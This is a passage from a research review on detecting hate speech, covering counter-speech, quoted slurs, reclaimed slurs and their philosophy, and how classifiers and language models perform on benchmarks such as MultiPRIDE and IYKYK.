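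A leading language model, which Yadav and Bhardwaj do not name, labelled all 416 sentences correctly. But the model had helped to write the benchmark, and the sentences come from only 40 templates. Yadav and Bhardwaj call the score an optimistic ceiling. Their main example shows that the labels are hard to choose. "She was called [SLUR]" is grammatically a report, and the woman's friend could post it as a complaint. During the test, the language model marked as borderline two templates that report a slur without condemning it.

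Mentions also cause false positives among ordinary tweets. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* examines non-hateful tweets that the best available detector for each language or country, usually Perspective API, placed in the top 0.5% by hate score. The largest source of error was offensive language that did not target a protected group, which made up 38% of all tweets in that top band. Most of the other errors were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, or tweets whose meaning depended on context or spelling. The paper doesn't give a separate share for quotation, but mentions are probably not the main source of error.

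The same study found that GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate only by also flagging many harmless tweets. The study's prompt told the model to ignore general profanity and merely offensive posts, but made no exception for posts that quote or condemn hate. An operator who copied that prompt would leave GPT-5.1 to decide how to treat counter-speech.

### Anger at hate

Counter-speech and hate both often sound angry or sad. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, examined whether classifiers confuse the two. They used texts that GPT-3.5 had written to match most of the categories in *HATECHECK*, and had GPT-4o label the emotion in each one.

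| Accuracy (%) | HateBERT | ToxDect | Perspective API | Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, positive emotion (811 texts) | 91 | 85 | 95 | 94 | 98 |
| Harmless, negative emotion (523 texts) | 32 | 48 | 83 | 85 | 94 |
| Hateful, negative emotion (2,976 texts) | 77 | 58 | 79 | 87 | 92 |

HateBERT flagged 68% of the harmless texts that expressed a negative emotion, nearly as large a share as of the hateful ones. ToxDect, a RoBERTa model, evidently still has this problem, even though its developers tried to remove bias against group names and dialect. For the larger Llama Guard model, the gap in flagging rates between positive and negative harmless texts is much smaller, at four percentage points.

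Emotion may not be the cause of the errors. A harmless text about a minority that expresses disapproval or sadness is often about discrimination, so it is more likely to contain words such as "racism" or to repeat a prejudice. Jin and colleagues did not compare texts that differed only in emotion. Pairs such as "I was sad to read '[GROUP] are scum'" and "I laughed at whoever wrote '[GROUP] are scum'" would better isolate its effect. The harm is similar either way, because people who are upset about hate are more likely to have their posts flagged than people who write cheerfully about the same groups.

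### Does the previous post help?

If a reply is unclear on its own, the obvious remedy is to include the post it answers. Studies disagree about how often this changes a human reader's judgement. For *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos and colleagues had one group of annotators label comments from Wikipedia discussions alone, and another group label them with the previous comment and the discussion title visible. The label changed for about 5% of the comments in one experiment. In early trials that showed more of the conversation, annotators tended to ignore it until the researchers asked them whether the previous comment was more or less toxic. A follow-up study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), found that annotators judged fewer posts toxic when they could see the previous one.

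Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) found a far larger effect in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*. Annotators sorted Reddit comments into hate speech, counter-speech and neutral, and their judgements changed for most comments when they saw the preceding comment.

The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. A reader can usually tell whether a comment is rude without seeing what came before it. But whether a comment is counter-speech depends by definition on what it answers, so "You're an idiot" can become counter-speech once the reader sees that it replies to a racist comment. The Wikipedia comments were also ordinary discussion, and most of them would not be toxic in any context. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often context matters for counter-speech.

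Context has helped models less than one would expect, although Yu and colleagues report significantly better results with it. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier work in which replies, usernames or article titles raised F1 by two to six points, but it cites other studies where generic context made no difference or made results worse. In Albanyan and Blanco's experiments, showing the model the hateful tweet along with the reply raised F1 for detecting opposing replies from 0.45 to 0.50 with BERT, but only from 0.57 to 0.58 with a version of BERT trained on tweets.

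The latest results are similar. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) labelled 7,388 pairs of posts and replies in English and Danish, and fine-tuned four multilingual models with and without the earlier post. Including the earlier post raised F1 on hateful replies from 0.65 to 0.67 for the best model but lowered it for the other three, in one case from 0.55 to 0.37. More surprisingly, the best model predicted whether a reply agreed with the earlier post almost as well without seeing that post (0.71) as with it (0.72).

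This suggests that the models were predicting agreement from the wording of the reply and made little use of the earlier post, though that post may still contain useful information. Noisy labels may partly explain why the models used it so little, since agreement between annotators on hate in the English tweets was only 0.46 (Krippendorff's alpha).

A lexical classifier could not use the earlier post properly even with perfect labels. Suppose someone posts either "[GROUP] should be allowed to live here" or "[GROUP] should be banned from living here", and someone else replies "I agree" or "I disagree". Agreeing with the ban and disagreeing with the permission are hostile, and the other two replies are harmless. Together, the two hostile conversations contain the same words as the two harmless ones, so adding up word weights fails for the same reason it fails with "not". A transformer can represent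 how the reply relates to the post, but it may not learn to if few training labels depend on it. Including the earlier post also adds hateful words to the input, so a model that reacts to words may flag the reply more often.

General language models may gain more from context than the small fine-tuned models in these studies, because they have been trained on many more conversations and an operator can specify which post to judge and which is only background. The operator still has to process longer inputs and deal with earlier posts that were deleted or posted as images.

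### Counter-speech that is itself abusive

Counter-speech is less polite than experts' replies make it look. In Albanyan and Blanco's corpus, only 21% of the replies that opposed a hateful tweet gave a reason, while 38% attacked its author, as in "You must be dumb or blind!" These shares may not hold elsewhere, because about 5,000 of the 5,652 replies answer 310 tweets, some of the supposedly hateful tweets are merely vulgar, and the definition of an attack includes making fun of someone.

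Some people would judge such replies like any other abuse, because an exemption would let users harass anyone they accused of hate. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people could use counter-speech to harass political opponents. They quote a 2023 TikTok policy that bans "retaliatory harassment" but permits counter-speech that does not harass. Others object that judging the replies this way treats the person who started the abuse and the person who swore back as equally guilty.

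For a hate speech classifier, identifying the target settles much of this dispute. "You must be dumb or blind" insults one person for what that person wrote, so it isn't hate speech under the definition that Röttger and colleagues use, though it may still break a platform's harassment rules. A reply that opposes racism by insulting gay people is hate speech. Dencker and colleagues label hatefulness and constructiveness separately, so a reply can be both hateful and constructive. But their definition of hate also covers degrading people over political differences, so many angry replies would count as hateful. A classifier trained on their labels would be a poor choice for a platform that wants to protect heated opposition to racism.

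The evidence on whether abusive counter-speech works is weak. *Not All Counterhate Tweets Elicit the Same Replies* (Albanyan, Hassan and Blanco, 2023) analyzes 2,621 replies to counter-speech. Counter-speech containing offensive words received slightly more agreement, and also more attacks on its author, but neither link was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Counter-speech that was less offensive than the tweet it answered received more agreement, and this link remained significant. The study was observational, so the topic or the audience could explain the difference.

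### Quotation as cover, and the harm of repeating a slur

An exemption for quotation also creates a loophole. Someone who wants to post "[GROUP] are scum" can write "A friend of mine says [GROUP] are scum. Interesting point." Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people can use mentioned language to hide what they really mean. One answer is to exempt a quotation only if the writer rejects it. Their own prompt does this by limiting the exception to text that debunks or counters hate. The post about the friend would then not be exempt, although people can still add an insincere "How awful!"

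But requiring people to explicitly reject the abuse they quote burdens those who report it. A woman who writes "A man on the bus called me a [SLUR] today" has not condemned the insult, and most readers would not need her to. A stricter rule catches more disguised hate but also removes more posts like hers. When a post only reports abuse, the writer's earlier posts or the replies would be better evidence than the sentence alone, and a moderator can check them.

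Some people object to repeating slurs even to condemn them. The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in 2013 that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, and that quotation marks do not lift the prohibition. On this view, a member of the targeted group who reads "Stop calling people [SLUR]" with the slur spelled out encounters it again, whatever the writer intended. Gligorić and colleagues also note that people disagree about whether mentioning certain slurs is acceptable, especially when a milder form such as "the n-word" is available.

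This objection is a reasonable argument for asking people to mask slurs, but a weak one for classifying their posts as hate speech. A writer who quotes a slur in full has not attacked anyone, and a platform can hide the word behind a warning without penalising them. Sometimes the exact word matters, for example when someone is documenting what an employer or a police officer said. The objection also doesn't apply to the many replies that repeat a hateful claim without a slur, such as the one about medieval stereotypes.

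Masking words can mislead a classifier trained on the masked texts. In an existing Hinglish collection, Yadav and Bhardwaj found that placeholders for removed words appeared only in the misogynistic comments. A rule that flagged any comment with a placeholder scored 100% without using anything else in the comment. A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat the mask as a sign of abuse, and would then flag posts by people who masked a word to avoid repeating it.

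## What makes a slur reclaimed, and how much of that is visible in the text?

People who quote a slur to condemn it mention the word without applying it to anyone. Someone who writes "Happy birthday to my favourite [SLUR]" applies it to a friend, so something other than quotation must make the greeting harmless. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and the information a classifier would need depends on which of them is right.

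### Pride and insular uses

In the 1980s, "queer" was the most common and most harmful slur for gay and trans people. Jusińska (2021), in *Slur Reclamation*, recounts how homophobia and a rise in anti-gay crime led activists to found groups such as Queer Nation. Some of its members produced "Queers Read This", a flyer handed out at New York's 1990 Pride parade that urged readers to adopt the word as an act of resistance. Most people outside the movement took the word as a synonym for "gay and lesbian", which the activists had not intended. Television programmes used it as a trendy word for gay men, and it is now mainly an umbrella term for people who are not heterosexual or not cisgender. Some people kept using it as an insult throughout.

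The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes pride reclamation from insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of the targeted group use the word in public to express pride in belonging and present it as a suitable name for the group. In insular reclamation, they use it among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and do not invite outsiders to use it. Jeshion's main example of insular reclamation is the n-word. According to the linguist Jacquelyn Rahman, whose work Jusińska summarises, its in-group use began among enslaved people, who applied it to one another as fellow survivors. Hip-hop made that use much more widely known in the late twentieth century, but it is still off limits to outsiders.

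For moderation, who is writing still matters a great deal after insular reclamation but hardly matters once pride reclamation has succeeded. For example, a straight lecturer can advertise a course in Queer Studies.

Either kind of reclamation takes a long time. In Jeshion's description, a few speakers depart from the established use, others imitate them, and eventually a new convention either replaces the old one or exists beside it. Until then both uses are current, and members of the group may disagree about whether to reclaim the word. Ritchie (2017), in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, quotes two opposing views of the n-word. Asim argues that Black people who embrace such language "shackle" themselves to white delusions, while Kennedy argues that many politically progressive African Americans use the word in defiance of racial subordination. So a group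 member's affectionate post may still offend other members.

### A second meaning, or an echo of the first?

Jeshion thinks a reclaimed slur acquires a second meaning. Speakers first pair the word with something positive, such as an open statement of pride or a proud tone of voice. When the word is used only within the group, they typically begin with irony. After enough repetition, the positive meaning becomes part of the word, which then has two senses, like "duck". If this is right, a classifier has to work out which sense the speaker intends. Language models do this well for words like "duck".

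In 2013 Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore asked why, if a slur has two meanings, an outsider can't choose the friendly one, just as anyone can use either sense of "duck". Jeshion answers that insular uses express solidarity over shared discrimination, so they exclude people who have not experienced it. Cepollaro (2017), in *Let's Not Worry about the Reclamation Worry*, adds that ordinary ambiguous words can have social restrictions too. The Italian "lei" means either "she" or a formal "you". "Lei gradisce del tè?" offers tea to someone the speaker addresses formally, but between close friends it means "Would she like some tea?" The listener works out the sense from their relationship with the speaker. This is a good defence of the second meaning, but it makes the task harder for a classifier, because a single post often doesn't show how the writer and the reader are related.

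In 2014 Claudia Bianchi proposed that speakers who reclaim a slur are ironically echoing hostile uses of it, which explains reclamation without giving the word a second meaning. In Bianchi's example, two gay friends, Al and Bob, are discussing a new colleague, and Al says "I'm sure Tom is a [SLUR]." Al is asserting that Tom is gay while mocking the idea that gay men deserve contempt. For the mockery to work, Bob has to recognise that Al rejects that idea, and Al's being gay is strong evidence that he does. An outsider who made the same remark might reject the idea just as sincerely, but anyone who overheard it could take it for an insult.

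On Bianchi's account, a classifier needs information about the speaker's attitude, as it does with sarcasm. Al's sentence doesn't provide it, because a homophobic colleague could say the same words.

Jeshion objects that an ironic use relies on the slur's hostile meaning and leaves it intact, so irony can't explain how a word like "gay" lost that meaning. People who call themselves queer today also usually aren't mocking anyone. Bianchi accepts that these words have been fully reclaimed, and that echoic use can change a word's meaning once it is widespread. Jusińska therefore treats the two accounts as describing different stages. Members of the group first echo the slur to reject it, then come to identify with that defiant use, and a new meaning becomes established as others imitate them.

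That fits the history of "queer" better than either account alone. It also suggests that a classifier's task changes over time, from detecting irony when people begin to reclaim a slur to distinguishing two established senses later.

### Who is speaking, and to whom

Ritchie keeps the second meaning but builds the speaker's identity into it. In "I'm going out with my [SLUR]s tonight", with a slur for women, the hostile sense adds that those women are despicable for being women. The reclaimed sense adds something like "we women are laudable for being women". A man can't use the reclaimed sense because he can't include himself in "we women". The word "we" has the same restriction, since "We get paid less than men for doing the same work" is about women only if a woman says it.

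On this account, only group members can use the slur in its reclaimed sense, so a classifier needs information about the speaker's group. That information is not enough, because, as Ritchie points out, a woman can also use the slur to insult another woman.

Cepollaro doubts that the hidden "we" is needed, since a scholar can talk about Queer Studies without identifying as queer. Ritchie had excluded words like "queer" because everyone can now use their reclaimed meaning, and had allowed that an outsider with "insider" status may count as one of the group in some conversations. Cepollaro replies that listeners must then judge the speaker's intentions and standing. If they can do that for outsiders, they can do it for members too, and the "we" no longer explains anything. The objection is convincing as an argument about meaning, but a classifier would need information about the speaker either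 way.

Anderson (2018), in *Calling, Addressing, and Appropriation*, follows the linguist Geneva Smitherman in distinguishing calling someone a [SLUR] from addressing someone as one. Addressing is the friendly act, and only members of the relevant community of practice can perform it. A community of practice is a group of people who develop shared values and ways of talking while doing something together. It is narrower than a race or a sexual orientation, which may contain many such communities with different customs. A classifier would need information about both the speaker and the addressee, including whether they share a community in which people greet each other this way.

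Greetings fit Anderson's distinction well, but Al's remark about Tom is harder to classify, because Al is speaking to Bob and applies the slur to Tom, who isn't there. One could reply that Bob is still a fellow member who will recognise the custom. But then the friendly act has to include more than addressing someone, and it becomes less clear how it differs from Bianchi's echo.

Anderson and Lepore's earlier account, that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, differs most from the others. It can explain reclaimed uses by exempting members of the targeted group from the prohibition. On this view, a classifier needs to know which words are currently prohibited, who is exempt, and whether the author is one of those people. Understanding the sentence better would add little.

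Calling members exempt describes the pattern without explaining it. Cepollaro notes that an account that doesn't treat hostility as part of a slur's meaning still has to explain why the hostile association fails when people reclaim the slur. A defender could answer that many social rules have such exceptions, such as a nickname that only family members may use. Lepore has since abandoned the account for another reason. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, describe an instructor who explained to a class a common Mandarin filler word that sounds like the n-word. The word caused outrage even though the instructor had announced it beforehand. Since nobody had used or even mentioned a prohibited word, a prohibition can't explain the reaction.

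Stojnić and Lepore conclude that a slur's offensiveness comes from its particular spellings and pronunciations, through the associations people have with them. This would explain why people can argue about whether the n-word is less offensive when it ends in "-a" instead of "-er", although it is the same word. Antony, in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that a sound or spelling offends because people recognise it as a form of a particular word. Classifiers have access to spelling, so if Stojnić and Lepore are right, part of what makes a slur offensive is visible in every post. But spelling doesn't identify the author, and Stojnić and Lepore also say that both forms of the n-word are unequivocally offensive when outsiders use them.

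### Can outsiders reclaim a slur?

Cepollaro imagines two gay men, John and Peter, and their mutual friend Bob, who knows that both are gay. John has spent his life campaigning against homophobia. Peter has told almost nobody that he is gay and never discusses gay rights. If each of them cheerfully referred to a friend with an anti-gay slur, Cepollaro would expect Bob to accept it from John but feel uneasy about Peter. Both men belong to the group, so membership alone can't explain the difference. Cepollaro suggests that acceptance depends on how believable the speaker's positive attitude is, and that belonging to the group is one of the safest ways to be believed.

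If so, some outsiders should be believable too. In *Who Reclaims Slurs?*, Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022) argue that outsiders do reclaim slurs in special circumstances, and that the usual restriction to members is only an approximation. Bianchi also allows selected outsiders to do so in carefully controlled situations, but she treats this as an extension of what members do.

The dispute is partly about who counts as an outsider. Ritchie mentions a Brazilian slur for people who live in slums, which rival football fans used against supporters of the club Flamengo. The supporters then adopted it as a term of solidarity. Ritchie treats this as very similar to in-group reclamation, because the rivals had aimed the word at the supporters. But someone who defines the group by where people live would count any supporter from a wealthy district as an outsider.

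For a platform, treating an outsider's use of a slur as an insult is probably accurate enough in most cases. A friendly use by an outsider usually depends on an audience that already knows and trusts them, and strangers who come across the post have no such relationship with them. The exceptions are still a reason not to assume that an outsider's use is always an insult. However, a platform's policy may be to remove every out-group use of certain slurs, even friendly ones, because of how they affect other readers.

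### Cues in the text

Pride is easy to recognise in person. Jeshion lists intonation, gesture, body language and overt statements among the ways speakers show it, but a written post can fully reproduce only the overt statements. Posts can contain other cues, but each also appears in hostile posts. The examples in this table are invented.

| Cue | Reclaimed use | Hostile use with the same cue |
|---|---|---|
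| First-person reference | "We [SLUR]s look after each other" | "We don't want [SLUR]s on our street" |
| Term of affection | "Love you, [SLUR]" | "Is the little [SLUR] crying, sweetheart?" |
| Event name | "See you at the [SLUR] March!" | "Ban the [SLUR] March and everyone on it" |
| Self-description | "Proud [SLUR], mother of two" | "I'm a [SLUR] myself, and we're all thieves" |

A classifier that takes grammar into account can handle some of these. In "We [SLUR]s look after each other" the slur applies to the writer, but in "We don't want [SLUR]s on our street" it applies to other people. A lexical classifier that gave "we" a negative weight would lower both scores. The event name is a little harder, because it shows that the slur is part of a name, which anybody may use, but not that the writer is friendly. The classifier has to ignore the slur and score the rest of the sentence.

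Self-descriptions are more useful because they supply the missing information about whether the speaker belongs to the targeted group. But someone who wants to insult a group can falsely claim to belong to it, and a reader can't detect the lie from the text alone. Even when the claim is true, the post may still be hateful, since members of a group can hold its other members in contempt.

Affection is probably the least reliable cue. Stojnić and Lepore illustrate this with "mudblood", a slur in the Harry Potter novels for wizards whose parents have no magic. "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" is coherent, but the word still offends. Outsiders can also copy the phrases that group members use with each other. Cepollaro describes a scene from the television series *Atlanta* in which Zan greets Alfred, a Black rapper, with "my" and the n-word in its "-a" form. Alfred answers, "Are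 you even black?" The greeting has two cues of reclaimed use, the affectionate "my" and the in-group spelling, but Alfred still needs to know whether Zan is Black. The characters go on to debate Zan's ethnic origins, so even seeing the speaker doesn't always show whether he belongs to the group.

Some reclaimed uses also contain more cues than others. People who use a slur with public pride have a reason to make the pride obvious, because they want to change how others see the group. Friends have no such reason, since they already know each other and what they mean. Insular uses are therefore likely to contain the fewest cues, although the speaker's identity matters most in them.

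### How much the author's identity is worth

Suppose 1,000 posts have the same wording and contain no cues. Half of the authors belong to the group. In-group authors mean contempt in 10% of their posts, and out-group authors in 80% of theirs. These numbers are invented.

| What the classifier knows about the author | Posts | Contempt meant | No contempt meant | Best label | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
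| In-group | 500 | 50 | 450 | Harmless | 50 |
| Out-group | 500 | 400 | 100 | Hateful | 100 |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 450 | 550 | Harmless | 450 |

Without the author's identity, a classifier can do no better than label every post harmless, which is wrong 45% of the time. With data on which authors belong to the group, its error rate falls to 15% (150 errors). Better language understanding can't close this 30-percentage-point gap, as with the identical birthday greetings earlier.

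The remaining 150 errors come from group members who mean the insult and outsiders who mean no harm. Reducing these errors would require other information, such as whether the author and the addressee are friends.

The size of the gap depends on the slur and on who uses it. Let *p* be the share of authors who belong to the group, *a* the share of in-group posts that express contempt, and *b* the share of out-group posts that do. The overall share of contempt is *c* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and the lowest possible error rates are:

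- without the author's identity, the smaller of *c* and 1 − *c*;
- with it, *p* × (the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × (the smaller of *b* and 1 − *b*).

If outsiders meant contempt in only 40% of their posts, the error rate would be 25% with or without the author's identity, because "harmless" would be the best label for both kinds of author. This is likely the case for a slur that has been through pride reclamation, like "queer". If outsiders still meant contempt 80% of the time but wrote only a tenth of the posts, the error rate would be 17% without the author's identity and 11% with it. Knowing the author's identity helps most when members and outsiders both use the word often and mean different things by it.

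How much it helps to know the author's identity also depends on the platform's policy. If the platform bans all out-group uses of the slur, the 100 friendly posts by outsiders in the table become violations, and knowing the author's identity would reduce the error rate from 45% to 5%.

In practice, a platform would often have to guess who belongs to the group, which intrudes on privacy and introduces errors. Suppose it guesses correctly for 80% of the authors in each half of the original example. Of the 500 people it takes for members, 400 are members and 100 are outsiders, and they write 120 contemptuous posts, which the classifier would miss. The 500 it takes for outsiders write 170 harmless posts, which it would flag. The error rate is then 29%, so guessing provides only about half the benefit of knowing who belongs. Most of the wrongly flagged posts, 90 of the 170, would come from group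 members mistaken for outsiders.

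## How well do models recognise reclaimed slurs, and how far do community members agree?

In the invented example of 1,000 identical posts, information about whether the author belonged to the group cut a classifier's errors by two thirds. Researchers have tested this on real posts, either by stating the author's identity in a prompt or by giving the classifier the author's profile. Both kinds of test depend on labels from people who often disagree.

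### Stating the author's identity

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took tweets that used a slur without apparent contempt, all by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and replaced the slur with a blank. They filled the resulting 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [SLUR] friendships are soooo important", with eight slurs for LGBTQ+ people. Six transgender or non-binary annotators, two for each post, judged whether the post would be harmful if written by an in-group author and if written by an outsider.

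The annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author was in-group and 82.4% harmful if the author was an outsider. The instructions explain part of this gap, because nine of the eleven kinds of harm they listed counted only if an outsider was responsible. In-group posts were more likely to be judged harmful when they applied the slur to other people. Outsiders' posts were less likely to be judged harmful when they quoted someone or discussed the slur itself.

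Dorn and colleagues then tested two toxicity classifiers (Perspective API and Detoxify, a free model related to BERT) and three language models. They used three prompts for the language models. The basic prompt contained the post and the definition of harm, the second also stated whether the post's author belonged to the group, and the longest added four worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

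In the paper, no model had an F1 above 0.24 on the 464 posts that clearly came from a group member, for instance because the author wrote "us". But F1 is misleading here because so few of these posts were harmful. The published recall figures all match multiples of one fifteenth, which implies that only 15 of the 464 were harmful. A classifier that caught all 15 and wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless posts would have an F1 of only 0.40.

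The same figures imply the false positive rates below. They are approximate, because the paper rounds precision to two decimals.

| Harmless posts flagged (harmful posts caught, of 15) | Basic prompt or post alone | Author's group stated | Worked examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 48% (9) | – | – |
| Perspective API | 18% (7) | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 59% (14) | 35% (12) | 15–22% (11) |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 45% (13) | 45% (13) | 15% (11) |
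| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 28% (11) | 11% (6) | 5% (5) |

Telling the model which group the author belonged to helped GPT-3.5 but made no difference to Llama 2, which improved only with worked examples. Mistral mostly became more lenient, and in the end it also missed ten of the 15 harmful posts. Detoxify's result is unfairly bad because Dorn and colleagues chose the original tweets from those it had rated highly toxic.

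The false positive rates in Dorn and colleagues' study suggest that the language models made some use of signs of in-group authorship in the text, although the paper concludes that they failed to do so. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 80% of all harmless in-group posts (assuming that 15.5% of the posts were harmful). The rate was lower for harmless posts with clear signs of in-group authorship, but still very high at 59%.

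The choice of slur also affected the models' scores much more than the annotators' judgements. With the basic prompt, the slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, compared with at most 5% in the annotators' judgements. Its effect on the models shrank as the prompt included more context.

### Author profiles

Platforms rarely know an author's identity, but they do have the author's profile. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, by Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, describes a competition that tested whether profiles help systems recognise reclaimed terms. The organisers released posts containing LGBTQ+ terms, and 19 teams built systems to decide whether the author was reclaiming the term. For Italian and Spanish posts, teams could also use the author's short biography.

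| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Labelled as reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Annotator agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro F1, post only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Organisers' BERT-type model, post only | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Best macro F1, post and biography | 0.90 | 0.74 | – |
| Organisers' BERT-type model, post and biography | 0.90 | 0.70 | – |

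The English score of 0.64 is worse than it looks, because a program that labelled every post "not reclaimed" would score 0.48. The winning system found 22 of the 59 reclaimed posts in the test set and wrongly labelled 45 others as reclaimed. It labelled 88% of all posts correctly, while the simpler program would have reached 91%.

Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues describe that system in *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE*. It looked up known reclaimed terms, retrieved the three most similar labelled posts and put both into a prompt for one of Anthropic's Claude models. The paper calls the model Claude 4.5 Haiku but gives the identifier of Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. The result may therefore be weak evidence of what a leading model could do in late 2026.

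The high Italian scores are partly due to a few words that strongly predict the label. One respelling of an anti-gay slur, with two letters swapped, appeared in up to 61 of the 139 reclaimed test posts and in no others. The word "trans", which is not a slur, appeared in 451 posts labelled "not reclaimed" and only five labelled "reclaimed". HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues, in *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPRIDE*, identified the words most strongly associated with either label in the training data. In Italian these included the respelled slur and "trans", and in Spanish they were mostly slurs and Pride hashtags. The associations were much weaker in English and Spanish than in Italian. A model could therefore do well in Italian by learning a short list of words, which would not help it with a new slur or a new spelling.

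The competition also didn't directly measure how often systems wrongly flagged posts. The "not reclaimed" label covers neutral statements as well as insults, so a system that missed a reclaimed post had not necessarily classified it as hate.

Biographies made little difference. In the 24 cases where a team or the organisers entered comparable systems with and without them, adding them raised the score nine times and lowered it 15 times. The largest gain was 0.03 and the largest loss 0.15. Some teams blamed biographies that said only things like "Music lover" or "Madrid".

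An author's identity may still be useful despite this result. Many biographies don't mention it, and the training sets contained only 207 reclaimed posts in Italian and 133 in Spanish. The organisers had also searched for posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", so the text often contained clues to the author's attitude. Identity should matter more for posts without such clues, like the birthday greeting to "my favourite [SLUR]", but the search would have missed most of those.

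In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tried to model tweet authors' identity explicitly. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label whether each author seemed to belong to or side with the LGBTQ+ community, based on the tweet and the author's biography. They trained one network to predict those labels and combined it with another trained to detect reclaimed slurs. The combined model had a macro F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single BERT-type model. Neither difference was statistically significant.

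The single model had also received the biographies, so the experiment compares two ways of using them and can't show whether having them helps. Because of the risks of such profiling, Tedeschini and Fasulo published no judgements about individual users.

### Disagreement among community members

The most detailed evidence on what group members think comes from Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They selected 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word (an insult for women). The 21 annotators belonged to the Black, LGBTQIA+ or women's communities, and each labelled posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Seven of them also gave interviews. The annotators came from professional networks in AI, and Chance and colleagues do not present them as representative.

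| Krippendorff's alpha | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, if the author is in-group? | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Is the use derogatory? (no assumption about the author) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Should a model report the post, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Should a model report the post, if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Overall | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

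The overall figures are roughly averages over seven questions, including an optional one on which agreement was close to zero. But agreement was low on every question. On whether the slur was reclaimed, all annotators gave the same answer for only 11–13% of the posts.

Alpha can be near zero even when annotators usually agree. If nearly everyone wants outsiders' posts with the n-word reported, chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. This may partly explain the −0.06, but it can't explain the result for reclaimed use, where annotators were rarely unanimous.

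Dorn and colleagues reported much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors, but the two results are hard to compare. Their annotators had a detailed definition of harm, and the researchers removed 88 posts that one annotator labelled "harmful" and the other "not harmful". Their kappa probably also gives partial credit for answers that are close but not identical. The annotators had three options and gave the same answer 83% of the time. If both annotators chose each option at the same rate as each other, they would agree by luck at least a third of the time, so an ordinary kappa could not exceed 0.75. Chance and colleagues gave no training and kept the disagreements because they wanted to study them.

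Some of the disagreement came from missing background knowledge. One post, using the b-word for women, said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé's album *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense, and they chose opposite labels for the post's context. Some posts used the f-word in its British sense of "cigarette", or the b-word for an actual dog.

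Other disagreements reflected different experiences of the words. One interviewee, who is trans, did not reclaim the f-word and regarded it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. To this interviewee, a gay man's cheerful use of the word was closer to an outsider's use, even though he and the interviewee both belong to the LGBTQIA+ community. Two interviewees said they had grown up hearing the b-word mainly as a misogynistic insult and had encountered its reclaimed uses only later, for example at college.

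### When the author is an outsider

Each annotator said whether they would want a post reported if its author were in-group, and whether they would if the author were an outsider. For the n-word and the f-word, they wanted fewer posts reported when the author was in-group. For the b-word, the difference was much smaller, perhaps because people of all genders now use it casually.

Annotators were more likely to change their answer if they thought the post expressed pride. They seldom did so if they considered the use derogatory, so contempt seemed to matter more to them than who expressed it. If the post discussed the slur itself, they were more likely to change their answer for the n-word but less likely for the f-word. None of these patterns was statistically significant, so they are better treated as ideas for a larger study than as rules for moderation.

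Chance and colleagues also compared the answers with Perspective API's "identity attack" scores. For each post, they took the difference between the score and the share of annotators who would report it. For example, a score of 0.80 for a post that one in six annotators would report gives a difference of 0.63. The table shows the average differences.

| | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
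| If the author is in-group | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| If the author is an outsider | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Perspective API's scores for posts containing the n-word were close to the scores annotators wanted for posts by outsiders, but far from those they wanted for posts by Black authors. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. One of the largest gaps was for a post whose author described getting drunk with friends and used the word for all of them.

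This comparison treats the score as an estimate of how many community members would report a post, which is not how Jigsaw defines it. A different average for one slur could therefore result from how the scores are scaled. The contrast between in-group and out-group authors is stronger evidence because it uses the same scoring for both groups.

### Eight models on the same posts

Chance and Chang used these 300 posts to audit four moderation systems and four general language models, with Perspective API for comparison. They compared each system's judgement of whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory with the annotators' majority label. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. It was generally highest for the b-word, and it was below zero for nearly every system on the n-word.

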